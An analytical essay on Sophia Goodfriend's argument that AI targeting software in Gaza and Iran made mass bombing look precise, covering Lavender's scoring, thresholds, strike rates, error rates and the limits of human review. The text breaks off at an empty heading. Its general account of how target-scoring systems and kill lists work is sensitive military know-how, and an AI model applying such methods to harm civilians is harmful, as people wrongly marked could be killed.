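# Sophia Goodfriend on precision and human oversight in military AI

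## What does Goodfriend argue, and what is her evidence?

Sophia Goodfriend is an anthropologist and journalist who studies how armies automate war, especially how the Israeli military uses artificial intelligence to choose targets. She received her doctorate in cultural anthropology from Duke University in 2024. She is now a research fellow at Pembroke College, Cambridge, and has a non-resident post at Harvard's Belfer Center. Most of her recent writing is about the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023.

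Goodfriend argues that software now does much of the sorting intelligence analysts once did by hand, so a military can find more targets and strike them faster. Officials call the software precise, which in her view makes a bigger campaign look careful, even humane. People then argue about the machine and lose sight of the commanders and politicians who decided how much to bomb and how many civilian deaths to accept. In "Kill Lists", an October 2024 essay for the London Review of Books, she writes that the algorithms gave "a veneer of technological precision" to largely indiscriminate destruction.

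Goodfriend criticised claims of military precision before the Gaza war. In July 2023 she wrote on the London Review of Books blog about an Israeli assault on Jenin, in the West Bank, and contrasted the damage with army press releases that promised more precise automated weapons. That October she published "Blunt Force" in The Baffler, an American magazine, with the subtitle "'Precision' warfare does not exist". The interview programme This Is Hell! summarised her argument as saying that nobody can bomb a civilian area from the air without immense damage to people, homes and infrastructure. That argument applies whether or not a military uses AI.

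By May 2026, on a Boston Review panel, she preferred to speak of automation, since "AI" lumps together tools as different as facial recognition and language models. Automation, she argued, takes discretion away from the many people who used to do a job and gives it to the few who oversee the system. She said Israeli intelligence chiefs in the 2010s hoped that machines would soon do 80 percent of their analysts' tasks. So her claim that the decisions remain human applies mostly to the top of the hierarchy and much less to the analysts. *Killing at Scale* (2025), a short commentary whose author cites her own interviews as "Goodfriend 2024", attributes the violence in Gaza to "concerted decisions" by a prime minister and his generals.

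Some of the bluntest versions of the argument come from people Goodfriend interviewed. Her April 2024 article for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, consists largely of other experts' views. In it, Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, said that overreliance on the systems makes the devastation look rational, and the technology reporter Brian Merchant said that AI gives militaries "a rationale to be more violent". Ben Daniel (2026) similarly concludes in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

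Goodfriend's journalism draws on the fieldwork for her dissertation, *Algorithmic Dispossession* (2024), for which she spent three years among Israeli intelligence veterans, Palestinian advocates and influencers, and ordinary civilians. She uses the title phrase for a process in which the commercial value of algorithms and the dispossession of Palestinians reinforce each other and entrench the war. Duke embargoed the text until September 2026, so until then most readers knew the fieldwork through her articles. Her articles also cover the commercial side of military AI. In *Deadly Slop* (2025), also for The Baffler, she describes conflict zones as "ideal innovation labs" for technology companies, and in *Militarised AI*, a January 2025 post, she traces what Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied to the Israeli army.

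### From data to strike

Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, describes the usual targeting cycle in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024). Drones, satellites, intercepted calls and decades of files on Palestinians yield far more material than analysts could read, so software sorts it first and flags a face, a vehicle or a rocket launch. Analysts, or further software, then search the results for something to attack. Since 2019 Israel has had a targeting directorate of several hundred people for this work. Sylvia explains in an earlier commentary that the air force kept running out of known targets a few weeks into each conflict, so the directorate's job is to build up a bank of targets in advance.

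Lavender is used at the analysis stage. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it as a tool that scores residents of Gaza on the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group. If the organisation has identified the method correctly, Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers supply data on a set of people whom the military already suspects and a far larger set whom nobody has classified. The algorithm finds features that the suspects share, then looks for the same features in everyone else. It has no set of confirmed civilians to learn from. In a 2021 book on military AI, Yossi Sariel, who led the signals intelligence unit Unit 8200, listed some plausible features, including membership of a chat group with a suspect and frequent changes of phone or address.

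Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a target. If they lowered this threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, the list would get longer even though the software and data hadn't changed. According to *Killing at Scale*, which relies here on the journalist Yuval Abraham, generals ordered a lower threshold after 7 October.

Habsora, or the Gospel, recommends structures as targets, as Lavender does people. Its recommendations reportedly include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", meaning civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. The NZ Herald describes machine-learning software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that soldiers use to query "the pool", a store of intercepts, satellite footage and social media data. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff until early 2023, boasted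 that the new tools supplied at least a hundred targets a day, about twice what intelligence units used to find in a year.

Goodfriend interviewed "Isaac", a reservist, for *The Israeli military and tech industry collaborate on user-friendly software tools* (2024). He compared the software to any other search engine, saying he typed a name into a bar and scrolled. Soldiers nicknamed one database "Facebook for Palestinians".

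An analyst next reviews the recommendation. The army says its goal for Habsora is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own. But in the investigation that Longreads excerpted, officers who had worked with Lavender described to Abraham 20-second checks on a system known to be wrong about 10 percent of the time. Planners choose a weapon and a time, and traditionally consult a military lawyer. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. Abraham's sources said that commanders had a fixed limit on civilian deaths, 15 to 20 for a low-ranking militant, and needed permission from higher up to exceed it.

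The last system in the sequence, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of people already on the list and alerts operators when one of those people enters a particular place, often the family home, so that the air force knows when to bomb. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function, but could not confirm its technical details. Goodfriend argues that, together, these systems let the army bypass many of the analysts, munitions experts and lawyers it once needed to validate a target.

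Goodfriend discusses the American Maven Smart System when she turns to the US-Israeli bombing of Iran in 2026. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot with technology companies that, as the Brennan Center explains, built AI to interpret drone and satellite footage. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, supplies the current software, which combines data from many sources and supports targeting. Vision of Humanity, a peace-research site, reports that 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

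Lavender, Habsora and Maven are decision support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions but leave the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Goodfriend writes that Israel "is not relying on fully autonomous weapons" in Gaza. Human Rights Watch agrees, and it had no obvious reason to understate the use of autonomous weapons, since it has long campaigned for a treaty against them. A treaty limited to such weapons would not cover Lavender.

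### Three rules from the laws of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to a strike regardless of the software used to plan it. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may attack only military objectives. The law presumes that a person is a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to minimize civilian harm, for instance by choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour.

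Lavender's scores mainly concern distinction, while the ceiling on civilian deaths mainly concerns proportionality. "Where's Daddy?" concerns precautions, because the army could have attacked the same man somewhere else. A commander at home with his family remains a lawful target, as Human Rights Watch notes, but an attack on him there must still satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions. The Israeli military says it applies these rules. In its response to the Lavender investigation, published by Fortune (2024), it denied carrying out strikes when it expects excessive collateral damage.

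### How far the evidence goes

Israel keeps these systems secret. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used them, or how much other intelligence went into a given strike. Most of what the public knows about their use comes from two investigations by +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The first, on Habsora, relies on interviews with seven current and former intelligence officials who spoke anonymously, as Common Dreams reported in December 2023. The second, on Lavender, was published in April 2024 and relies on interviews with six officers. Outsiders cannot question these sources or tell whether any of them contributed to both investigations.

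The army describes Lavender more modestly, as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and an intelligence official quoted in the NZ Herald said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Calling Lavender just a database is hard to reconcile with a presentation that the head of AI at the army's Unit 8200 gave in February 2023, before the war. It described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, which rated people by their suspected links to militants. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or a close relative. That is a reasonable inference, and it does not depend on anonymous sources. But the presentation is evidence only of how the tool scored people, not of what officers did with the scores that October.

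Reporting outside +972 offers some corroboration. The New York Times spoke to nine senior Israeli and American security officials and reported, in Ynet's summary, that Israel had used AI to create lists of potential airstrike targets. The Jerusalem Post relayed a report that senior Israeli officers disagreed over whether the machines' recommendations received enough scrutiny. It therefore seems fairly well established that the army used AI to produce targets, but fewer sources support the details of how officers reviewed them.

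In his earlier commentary, Sylvia doubted that Habsora could do what reporters said it did. Such a system would have to take in data in many formats, judge how reliable each item was, combine it all with existing records and produce a target that a commander could act on, along with an estimate of civilian casualties. He thought that no other military had anything close and that commanders would hardly have trusted it. He found it more likely that software picked out patterns while people created the actual targets. He partly changed his view after the Lavender reports, writing that they had challenged many of his assumptions and that the number of strikes suggested people were not fully creating, or at least not thoroughly analysing, each target. He still warned that nobody could verify the claims without access to the systems.

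Sylvia's doubts about Habsora weaken only part of Goodfriend's argument. If the system is cruder than reported, then people did more of the work, which strengthens her claim that the decisions were human but weakens her claim that the software made the pace possible. Even in his sceptical piece, Sylvia concluded that human operators approved every strike with full knowledge of what it would do. Anthony King, who spoke to 126 people in the US, Britain and Israel for a book on military AI, likewise holds that AI augments warfare and does not automate it. Amer Alnajar, reviewing the book, thinks King's own evidence on Habsora's output counts against that thesis.

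Goodfriend's interviews provide direct testimony about pressure from commanders, which is where her case most needs it, but rather little evidence of how Lavender works. Her interviewees in "Kill Lists", whose names she changed, were often willing to talk because they had already broken with the army. "Avi" and "Gal" organised a 2014 letter in which 43 veterans of Unit 8200 refused to take part in operations against Palestinians, and "David" had signed a refusal letter only days before he met Goodfriend. Avi, who was conscripted in 2000, was reacting to press reports about AI kill lists, so his account is not first-hand evidence of them. David and "Alon", however, were on intelligence bases in October 2023. Both describe commanders who wanted more targets and were not particular about how they got them. David says his superiors "lowered their standards".

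Goodfriend appears to quote the same remark differently in two pieces, which should count as one witness. In "Kill Lists", Alon says that after 7 October the simplest thing was to "let the machines do it", and says separately that the army wanted to bomb as much as it could. In *Killing at Scale*, an unnamed reservist says in a single sentence that the army wanted to bomb as much as possible, "so they let the machines do it". The "so" makes explicit a causal link that Alon leaves implicit in the earlier version. The change is small and probably faithful to what he meant.

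Goodfriend's figures for the pace of strikes are easier to check. She told the Boston Review panel that Israel struck Gaza once every two minutes at the height of the bombing, and that Israel and the United States struck Iran once every 77 seconds. The Gaza figure is consistent with *Killing at Scale*, which gives 1,500 targets for the first 48 hours, or one every 1.9 minutes. The faster rate in Iran may owe as much to the number of aircraft as to the software, because two air forces bombed Iran and only one bombed Gaza.

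## Does AI make attacks more precise?

"Precision" can mean that a weapon lands where the crew aimed it, that the attackers correctly identified who or what was there, or that the attack harmed few civilians. Spokesmen and critics often switch between these meanings. Lavender and Habsora mainly affect identification. A bomb's accuracy depends on its guidance kit and the pilot, while civilian harm also depends on the size of the bomb, the hour of the attack and the number of deaths a commander will accept.

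NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows how an accurate weapon can hit the wrong target. In *Kill Chain*, the historian Kevin T. Baker writes that CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav supply directorate but no coordinates, so they worked out a location from three outdated maps. They picked a building 440 metres away that the embassy had recently moved into. The bombs hit that building and killed three journalists. Baker also describes Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's high-value targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. The bombs were precise, but none of the strikes killed its intended target.

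Correct identification doesn't guarantee low civilian harm either. Noah Sylvia points out in his RUSI commentary that a 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit is a precision weapon, yet it has a lethal radius of hundreds of metres. In *‘Lavender’*, officers told Abraham (2024) that the army bombed suspected militants in their homes "as a first option" because they were easiest to find there. If the man is at home and the bomb hits the house, the strike is precise in two senses but may still kill his whole family. Even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone, the reported limit of 15 to 20 civilians per low-ranking militant would have permitted those deaths.

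The army says its models also estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, and Sylvia sees no reason to doubt the estimates. But if the limit is 15 civilian deaths, a strike accurately predicted to kill 12 would still be allowed.

### Precision as a political promise

In *Killing at Scale*, Goodfriend traces the appeal of AI targeting to a dispute within Israel. In March 2016, in the occupied West Bank city of Hebron, the soldier Elor Azaria shot dead Abdel Fattah al-Sharif, a Palestinian assailant who was already lying immobilised on the ground. A military court tried Azaria for manslaughter, and tens of thousands of Israelis protested against an army they considered weak. Following the scholars Yagil Levy and Rebecca Stein, Goodfriend treats the affair as a tipping point. Since the early 2000s, military leaders had promised that drones, cameras and sensors would make the occupation less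 intrusive and easier to sustain, but the growing right wanted more visible force. According to Goodfriend, the army responded with shoot-to-kill instructions, more frequent drone strikes and published lists of the Palestinians it had killed.

Aviv Kochavi became chief of staff in 2019 and pledged to create a "lethal, innovative and efficient fighting force". Goodfriend thinks "lethal" was meant for the right, and "innovative and efficient" for centre-left Israelis who still imagined a humane, well-managed occupation. In the same years, intelligence units took in fewer conscripts with good Arabic and moved more of them into technical jobs. In 2021 Kochavi told reporters that "AI makes our fighting more moral", because the army had a precise intelligence address for every bomb. He was drawing a conclusion about civilian harm from a claim about identifying targets.

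Following Levy, Goodfriend argues that such claims reassured centrist Israelis because technical precision made the violence look rational and restrained, even as death tolls rose every year. Downey (2025) similarly argues in *The alibi of AI* that military AI exonerates politicians who pursue "forever" wars. Kochavi's speeches are good evidence of what the army promised, but Goodfriend cites no polling to show that centrists believed him, so that step depends on Levy's judgement. The Azaria affair can't be the whole explanation because, as Goodfriend acknowledges, the Pentagon also made lethality a key concept in its 2018 defence strategy, and American generals did not face the Azaria protests.

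None of the new systems warned the army of the attack on 7 October 2023. Two days later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met his cabinet and Herzi Halevi, who had succeeded Kochavi. Goodfriend cites an account by Nahum Barnea, a columnist for Yedioth Ahronoth, in which Netanyahu heard that the air force had attacked 1,500 targets and demanded, "Why not 5,000?" Halevi replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. Netanyahu said he wasn't interested in targets and told him to "take down houses, bomb with everything you have". Goodfriend writes that the army complied, and that intelligence units used AI to produce as many targets as possible. Her interviewee, who held a lower rank, said that commanders "let the machines do it" during those weeks.

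Barnea's story needs some caution because it makes Halevi look more scrupulous than his prime minister, and Barnea told it in a profile of Halevi. The profile was one of several appreciations that followed the general's departure in March 2025, according to Globetrotter's *Bomb with Everything You Have* (2025). The army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, is a better witness to the mood. Early in the war he said that the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage", as Goodfriend reported in +972 Magazine. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, concludes that Gaza changed the case for AI targeting from accuracy to speed.

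### How fast were the strikes?

Goodfriend gave the Boston Review panel rates of one strike every two minutes in Gaza and one every 77 seconds in Iran, or 720 and about 1,120 strikes a day. She named no source for either rate, but published counts are close to both.

In Gaza, 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours is an average of 750 a day. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (Anzalone, 2025) retells Barnea's story with 1,500 targets per day, twice that rate, but Goodfriend and Globetrotter both treat the figure as a two-day total. The pace soon fell. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) uses the Israeli army's claim of 11,000 targets in 23 days, an average of 478 a day. PBS News Hour reported that by mid-December the army claimed more than 22,000, or roughly 320 a day since the war began.

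The figure for Iran fits the first two weeks. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, conservatively estimates 1,000 targets a day for the first four days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives the Pentagon's count of 15,000 targets struck by American and Israeli forces by day 14, or one every 81 seconds. Sandboxx, a military news site, puts the average over the first ten days at one every 100 seconds.

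Over the whole campaign, the pace was much slower. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of 13,000 American targets in 38 days. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw reports that Israel claimed just over 4,000 in about the same period. Together, these counts average about one target every three minutes. CSIS credits Israel with more than half of the first 15,000 targets, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

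| Campaign | Targets declared or estimated | Average per day | One every | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first 48 hours, 2023 | 1,500 | 750 | 1.9 minutes | *Killing at Scale* |
| Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | 478 | 3 minutes | Airwars |
| Lebanon, first 24 hours of the September 2024 escalation | 1,600 | 1,600 | 54 seconds | Airwars |
| Iran, first 4 days, 2026 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds | Airwars |
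| Iran, first 14 days, 2026 | 15,000 | 1,070 | 81 seconds | CSIS |
| Iran, US forces only, 38 days, 2026 | 13,000 | 340 | 4.2 minutes | Klare |

These are counts of targets, whereas Goodfriend refers to strikes. Airwars warns that a target may take several strikes and a strike may involve several bombs, with no standard ratio between them. The close match with her figures is therefore reassuring, but the comparison is not exact.

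The pace of strikes in the table doesn't rise steadily from Gaza to Iran. On one day in 2024, Israel alone hit more targets in Lebanon than two air forces hit on an average day in Iran. A target list drawn up in advance can produce a burst like that. CSIS notes that American forces began the Iran war with a long-standing list and struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace eased as planners rationed expensive missiles, picked up again once aircraft could fly safely over Iran, and then settled at 300 to 500 a day. By then aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest and the original list had probably run down, and software can shorten only some of those delays.

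### Unguided bombs

*Nearly half of the Israeli munitions dropped on Gaza are imprecise*, a December 2023 CNN report by Bertrand and Lillis, cites an American intelligence assessment that 40 to 45 percent of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza by then were unguided. That is between 11,600 and 13,050 bombs.

According to Abraham's sources, some of this happened because the army saved its expensive guided bombs for senior figures rather than use them on low-ranking suspects (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). One intelligence officer called these suspects "garbage targets". If this is right, more automated targeting made the weapons used less accurate on average, because Lavender added thousands of junior suspects to the list and planners judged that they weren't worth a guided bomb. The American figures confirm that Israel used unguided bombs in bulk, but not that it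 chose them by the target's rank, because the figures don't show which bombs were used on which targets.

An Israeli spokesman defended the use of unguided bombs to PBS News Hour. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Amid outcry over civilian casualties in Gaza* said pilots can drop them quite accurately from a dive, and the assessment implied that Israel's share of guided weapons was historically high for urban warfare. These points fairly address weapon accuracy, but an accurate bomb can still kill a family in the same building as the target.

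### Does the software make mistakes?

At the panel, Goodfriend said that anomaly detection in the Maven Smart System has a "really, really high error rate" when the terrain differs from that in its training images. She also said that the tools Israel uses to translate intercepted Palestinian communications constantly mistranslate words, and that these errors can carry over into later stages of targeting.

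Both are plausible. Maven finds objects with computer vision, and a model trained to recognize missile launchers in one landscape may do badly in another. But Goodfriend gave no error rates, and "high" could mean that the software misses real targets or flags things that aren't targets. False alarms are the greater danger for civilians, and they can outnumber correct alerts even when the false-alarm rate sounds low. Suppose analysts search 10,000 satellite images, of which 50 show a launcher. A detector that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other images will produce about 45 correct alerts and 100 false ones. If unfamiliar terrain raises the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, the detector will produce nearly 500 false alerts for the same 45 correct ones. Whether those false alerts lead to strikes depends on the people who check them.

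Outsiders have little to check Goodfriend's claims against. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Suchman notes that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details needed to assess systems that predict threats and select targets. The Israeli army may not know its own error rate, because it stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants, according to +972 reporting that Sylvia cites. In a later article (2025) for IEMed, a Mediterranean research institute, Sylvia argues that the army does not seem to regard the continued killing of civilians as an error that needs correcting.

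Baker gives an earlier example of a military that trusted its own numbers. In the Vietnam War, the US Air Force scattered about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and computers in Thailand predicted where supply convoys would be. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA found that the claims for one year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in North Vietnam.

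### The case that AI saves civilians

Misztal takes the opposite view in Fox News' *Israeli-deployed AI in Gaza likely helps IDF reduce civilian casualties, expert says*. He is an expert at JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes American military cooperation with Israel. He argues that machine learning narrows down the likely targets and reduces mistakes, and that a human analyst and a military lawyer then review each target. In his best example, an Israeli bomb in 2021 collapsed a tunnel and brought down the residential building above it. With better maps, he says, the army can block a tunnel at a junction with nothing built above it.

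Misztal is less convincing on Lavender. He describes it as a facial recognition tool, which doesn't match the army's own pre-war presentation of software that rated people by their links to militants. The article supports him with an Associated Press finding that the proportion of women and children among the dead had fallen sharply, but it could have fallen for other reasons, such as the move from bombing to ground fighting. The timing doesn't support him either, because Abraham's sources say the army relied on Lavender most heavily in the first weeks, before the proportion fell.

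Sylvia agrees with Misztal about what the technology could do. Software could combine several kinds of intelligence on a suspect, or show a planner how many people each choice of bomb and location would endanger. With a high threshold for identification, fewer civilians would die by mistake. But Sylvia objects that Israel instead used AI to "expand and expedite" its targeting. Like Goodfriend, he blames the resulting failures on human choices.

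Misztal could be right about individual strikes even if Goodfriend is right about the war as a whole. If AI cut civilian deaths per strike by a third while the number of strikes quadrupled, total deaths would still rise to about 2.7 times the earlier level. Misztal offers no figures for deaths per strike with and without the software, so the actual change per strike is unknown.

### Gaza without AI

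Earlier wars are a rough guide to how many targets Israel would have attacked without the new systems. Airwars cites +972's reporting that the air force used to attack 100 to 200 targets a day and eventually ran out of targets of military value. At that pace it would have hit between 2,300 and 4,600 targets in 23 days, compared with the 11,000 it declared. An analysis in Responsible Statecraft puts the number of targets in the first two months at roughly 25,000, more than four times as many as in previous Gaza wars. Jonathan Conricus, a former army spokesman, told Fox News that without AI Israel would have to multiply its intelligence infrastructure, which was "not a viable option". He was praising the technology, but his statement supports Goodfriend's claim that automation made attacks on this scale possible.

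AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. After 7 October the government wanted a far larger war than before and would have pressed for more targets whatever tools the army had. In the Kosovo war, General Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets, and Baker writes that this made it easy to justify almost any target's connection to the Serbian leadership. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports that American aircraft flew around 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003. Goodfriend compares the ruins of Gaza to the Blitz and Vietnam. Demand for speed can also come before the software. Sylvia said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly.

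How much AI affected the number of dead depends largely on what Halevi would have done without enough approved targets. If he had insisted on approval, the bombing would have slowed, which would mean that AI made a large difference. If Netanyahu had overruled him, the air force would have destroyed houses anyway, which would mean that the software mostly provided a justification. Barnea's account is consistent with both possibilities.

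There is better evidence that policy affects how many civilians die in each strike. A commentary published by Georgia Tech (2026) argues that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably matter more in Gaza than undue trust in machines. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Israel’s Irregular Warfare Paradox* contrasts the army's scorched-earth approach in Gaza with its "more surgical" war on Iran. Airwars' figures also differ between the two wars. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel declared 900 targets in Iran, and Airwars documented more than 200 civilian deaths, about one for every four or five targets. In Gaza, it documented more than 6,000 civilian deaths in the first month, or more than one for every two targets Israel had declared by 1 November 2023. Gaza is far more crowded, and Airwars cautions against inferring civilian harm from strike counts. Still, the gap is hard to attribute to software,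 because Israel had AI targeting tools before both wars.

### Is accuracy the right question?

At the Boston Review panel, the moderator, Lily Hu, asked whether this line of criticism concedes too much. Critics who show that a system is inaccurate accept accuracy as the standard for judging a war, and they would have nothing left to say if the military fixed its maps and facial recognition. She asked how critics could expose false claims of precision while also rejecting that standard. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered that engineers who had worked in planning offices during the Second World War wanted to make military decisions less ad hoc, and that by the Vietnam War planners were already doing calculations for this purpose, often with tables instead of computers.

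Baker thought the dilemma arises only for critics who treat the technology as the main actor. He said these systems often hit exactly what the user requests, and the choice of what to request is political. Whether a war is legal or moral, and whether to fight it at all, are also political questions. He was frustrated that early discussion of the Iran war focused on whether the language model Claude had bombed a site, which crowded out discussion of the war itself.

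His answer works well against Kochavi's claim that an address for every bomb makes fighting moral. It is less satisfying about misidentification, because the laws of war require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, and a critic can hold an army to that duty without accepting anything it says about efficiency. Baker does this himself in *Kill Chain*, where he argues against fast targeting partly on the grounds that all fifty of Garlasco's strikes missed the man they targeted.

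## Does a person who approves each strike control it?

Militaries usually respond to worries about targeting software by pointing to the human in the loop, a person who must approve the machine's recommendation before it takes effect. Israel says that an intelligence analyst checks each target, a military lawyer may advise, and a commander decides. The army defended this account again in September 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The Irish Times article *‘You hack her phone, then you kill her’* (2026) covers what Israeli intelligence officers told the film's co-director, Yuval Abraham, about their tactics in Gaza.

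*IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, a Jerusalem Post article that relies mostly on unnamed sources, reports that trained air force officers and military lawyers take part in targeting decisions. It also says that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared nearby, and that the army never meant strikes within its limits on civilian deaths to be approved automatically. Diverting a missile is real control over civilian harm, but someone watching from above can see a child walk into the street and still not know whether the man in the house is a militant.

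Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in 2026 that humans make the final decisions in Iran. Georgia Tech's commentary cites a Washington Post report that Maven, combined with the language model Claude, helped American forces strike 1,000 targets on the first day. Many teams can review targets at once, so each person may have had longer to decide than the average of a minute or so per target. Even if Cooper's statement is true, it leaves open how long each person looked and what they looked at.

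Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army, calls Habsora a decision support tool whose recommendations commanders "may choose to disregard", in an article quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. An officer is therefore formally free to reject a recommendation, but in practice that freedom depends on having enough time and information to find a reason to do so, and on how superiors would react.

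### The 20-second check

In the first weeks of the Gaza war, according to Abraham, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping permission to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that the 20-second check was mainly to make sure the target was a man.

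At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 26 eight-hour shifts to review 37,000 names. Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent would mean that about 3,700 of those people were wrongly marked. Checking that the target is male removes only the women among them. If a fifth of the 3,700 were women, a check that caught all of them would still leave 2,960 wrongly marked men.

These numbers count people marked, many of whom the army may never have found or attacked. The 10 percent also depends on who counts as a militant. As Goodfriend noted in +972 Magazine, Lavender misidentified people at this rate "even by its own lax criteria", so under a stricter definition there would be more errors in the same list.

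Abraham attributes the often-repeated 20-second figure to one source, who was describing their own habit. Goodfriend, however, writes that "intelligence officers" admitted to it. The 206-hour total therefore shows how little time it would take to check the whole list at that rate, not how many hours the army actually spent.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, go further and call the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a later Washington Post investigation to argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept, but they make this point only in a footnote. Their argument doesn't rule out short checks, since a commander can set a low confidence threshold for the list while an officer further down the chain of command spends 20 seconds on each name. If commanders did choose the level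 of confidence, that supports Goodfriend's view that people made the important decisions.

No one had to work so fast just because the list was long. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in under eight days. Israel's targeting directorate had several hundred people, though they also had other work. Ten minutes may still be far too little to establish that someone belongs to an armed group, but a commander who wanted longer checks could have slowed the strikes or assigned more staff.

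### What the reviewer sees

Goodfriend's interviews describe what the work was like, which figures for review times don't show. Isaac, the reservist who compared the targeting software to a search engine, told Goodfriend that the databases were familiar, "like looking up a friend on social media". She writes that he spent the first months of the war on an intelligence base, where the army encouraged him to use algorithm-generated lists to help coordinate strikes. Another veteran, "Ben", served in a big-data unit in 2014 alongside civilian contractors in jeans and t-shirts. He said the "civilian tech vibe" made it easy to treat military service as a way to find a job in the technology industry.

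In a 2026 conference abstract, *Israel, AI, and the Military*, Goodfriend argues that layers of software distance soldiers from the violence they direct. People who coordinate airstrikes know the battlefield through keyword searches and machine-translated transcripts. In her view, this weakens their capacity for moral reasoning, leaves them less skilled and speeds up the killing.

The claim about skill is easier to defend, because more time helps only analysts who have the evidence and know how to check it. Goodfriend has also reported that intelligence units took in fewer conscripts with good Arabic. An analyst who can't understand the original call can't tell that the software has mistranslated it, even with an extra hour. An analyst who sees a score but not the messages and phone records behind it can't check the score either.

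Moral erosion is harder to establish through interviews. Bomber crews and artillery gunners killed people they never saw long before targeting databases existed, so Goodfriend needs to show that software adds to the effect of distance. Veterans can describe how the work felt only in retrospect, and several of those she interviewed had already turned against the army. Their refusals suggest that they, at least, had kept their moral judgement. She may be least likely to hear from the soldiers whose judgement eroded most.

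Ben Daniel similarly argues that scores reduce people in Gaza to entries on a list and let officers think of themselves as "mere technicians". This is his interpretation of the system, and he does not compare these officers with those who worked from paper files.

### Why would an officer approve too much?

Human review of a strike can be weak for several reasons, which critics of military AI often don't distinguish. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer with this bias would accept bad advice from software even with plenty of time and no pressure from commanders. An officer with too little time may distrust the software but be unable to look for its mistakes. And if commanders demand more targets, an officer may approve one despite knowing it's doubtful.

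The remedies differ too. Better training or a better display might reduce automation bias. More staff or fewer strikes would address a lack of time. Only a commander can withdraw an order, so if the orders are the main problem, teaching junior officers to be sceptical of algorithms will achieve little.

Goodfriend's strongest evidence is about orders. David and Alon, the two veterans who were on intelligence bases in October 2023, described superiors who wanted more targets, and Isaac's account of official encouragement is consistent with theirs. She also argues that generating targets quickly creates a need to authorise them quickly, but her evidence for this is Abraham's 20-second source. War on the Rocks, an American military affairs site, uses the term "compression risk" for the danger that review becomes box-ticking as the time between detection and strike shrinks. Israeli army officials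 accept a version of this point. They told The Jerusalem Post that more mistakes happen in operations such as the June 2024 rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani, because the people involved have less time to understand the battlefield.

Goodfriend has much less evidence of automation bias, and she doesn't use the term in her 2024 articles on Lavender and the army's software or in the 2026 abstract. She comes closest when she quotes Ben Saul, who spoke to her of overreliance, and the legal scholar Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, who was struck by the autonomy and reliability "that the armed forces gave this technology". Gurmendi Dunkelberg is describing the armed forces' trust in the technology. An officer who adopts Lavender's list because the army has authorised it may be following instructions rather than showing a psychological bias.

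### An experiment with Israeli personnel

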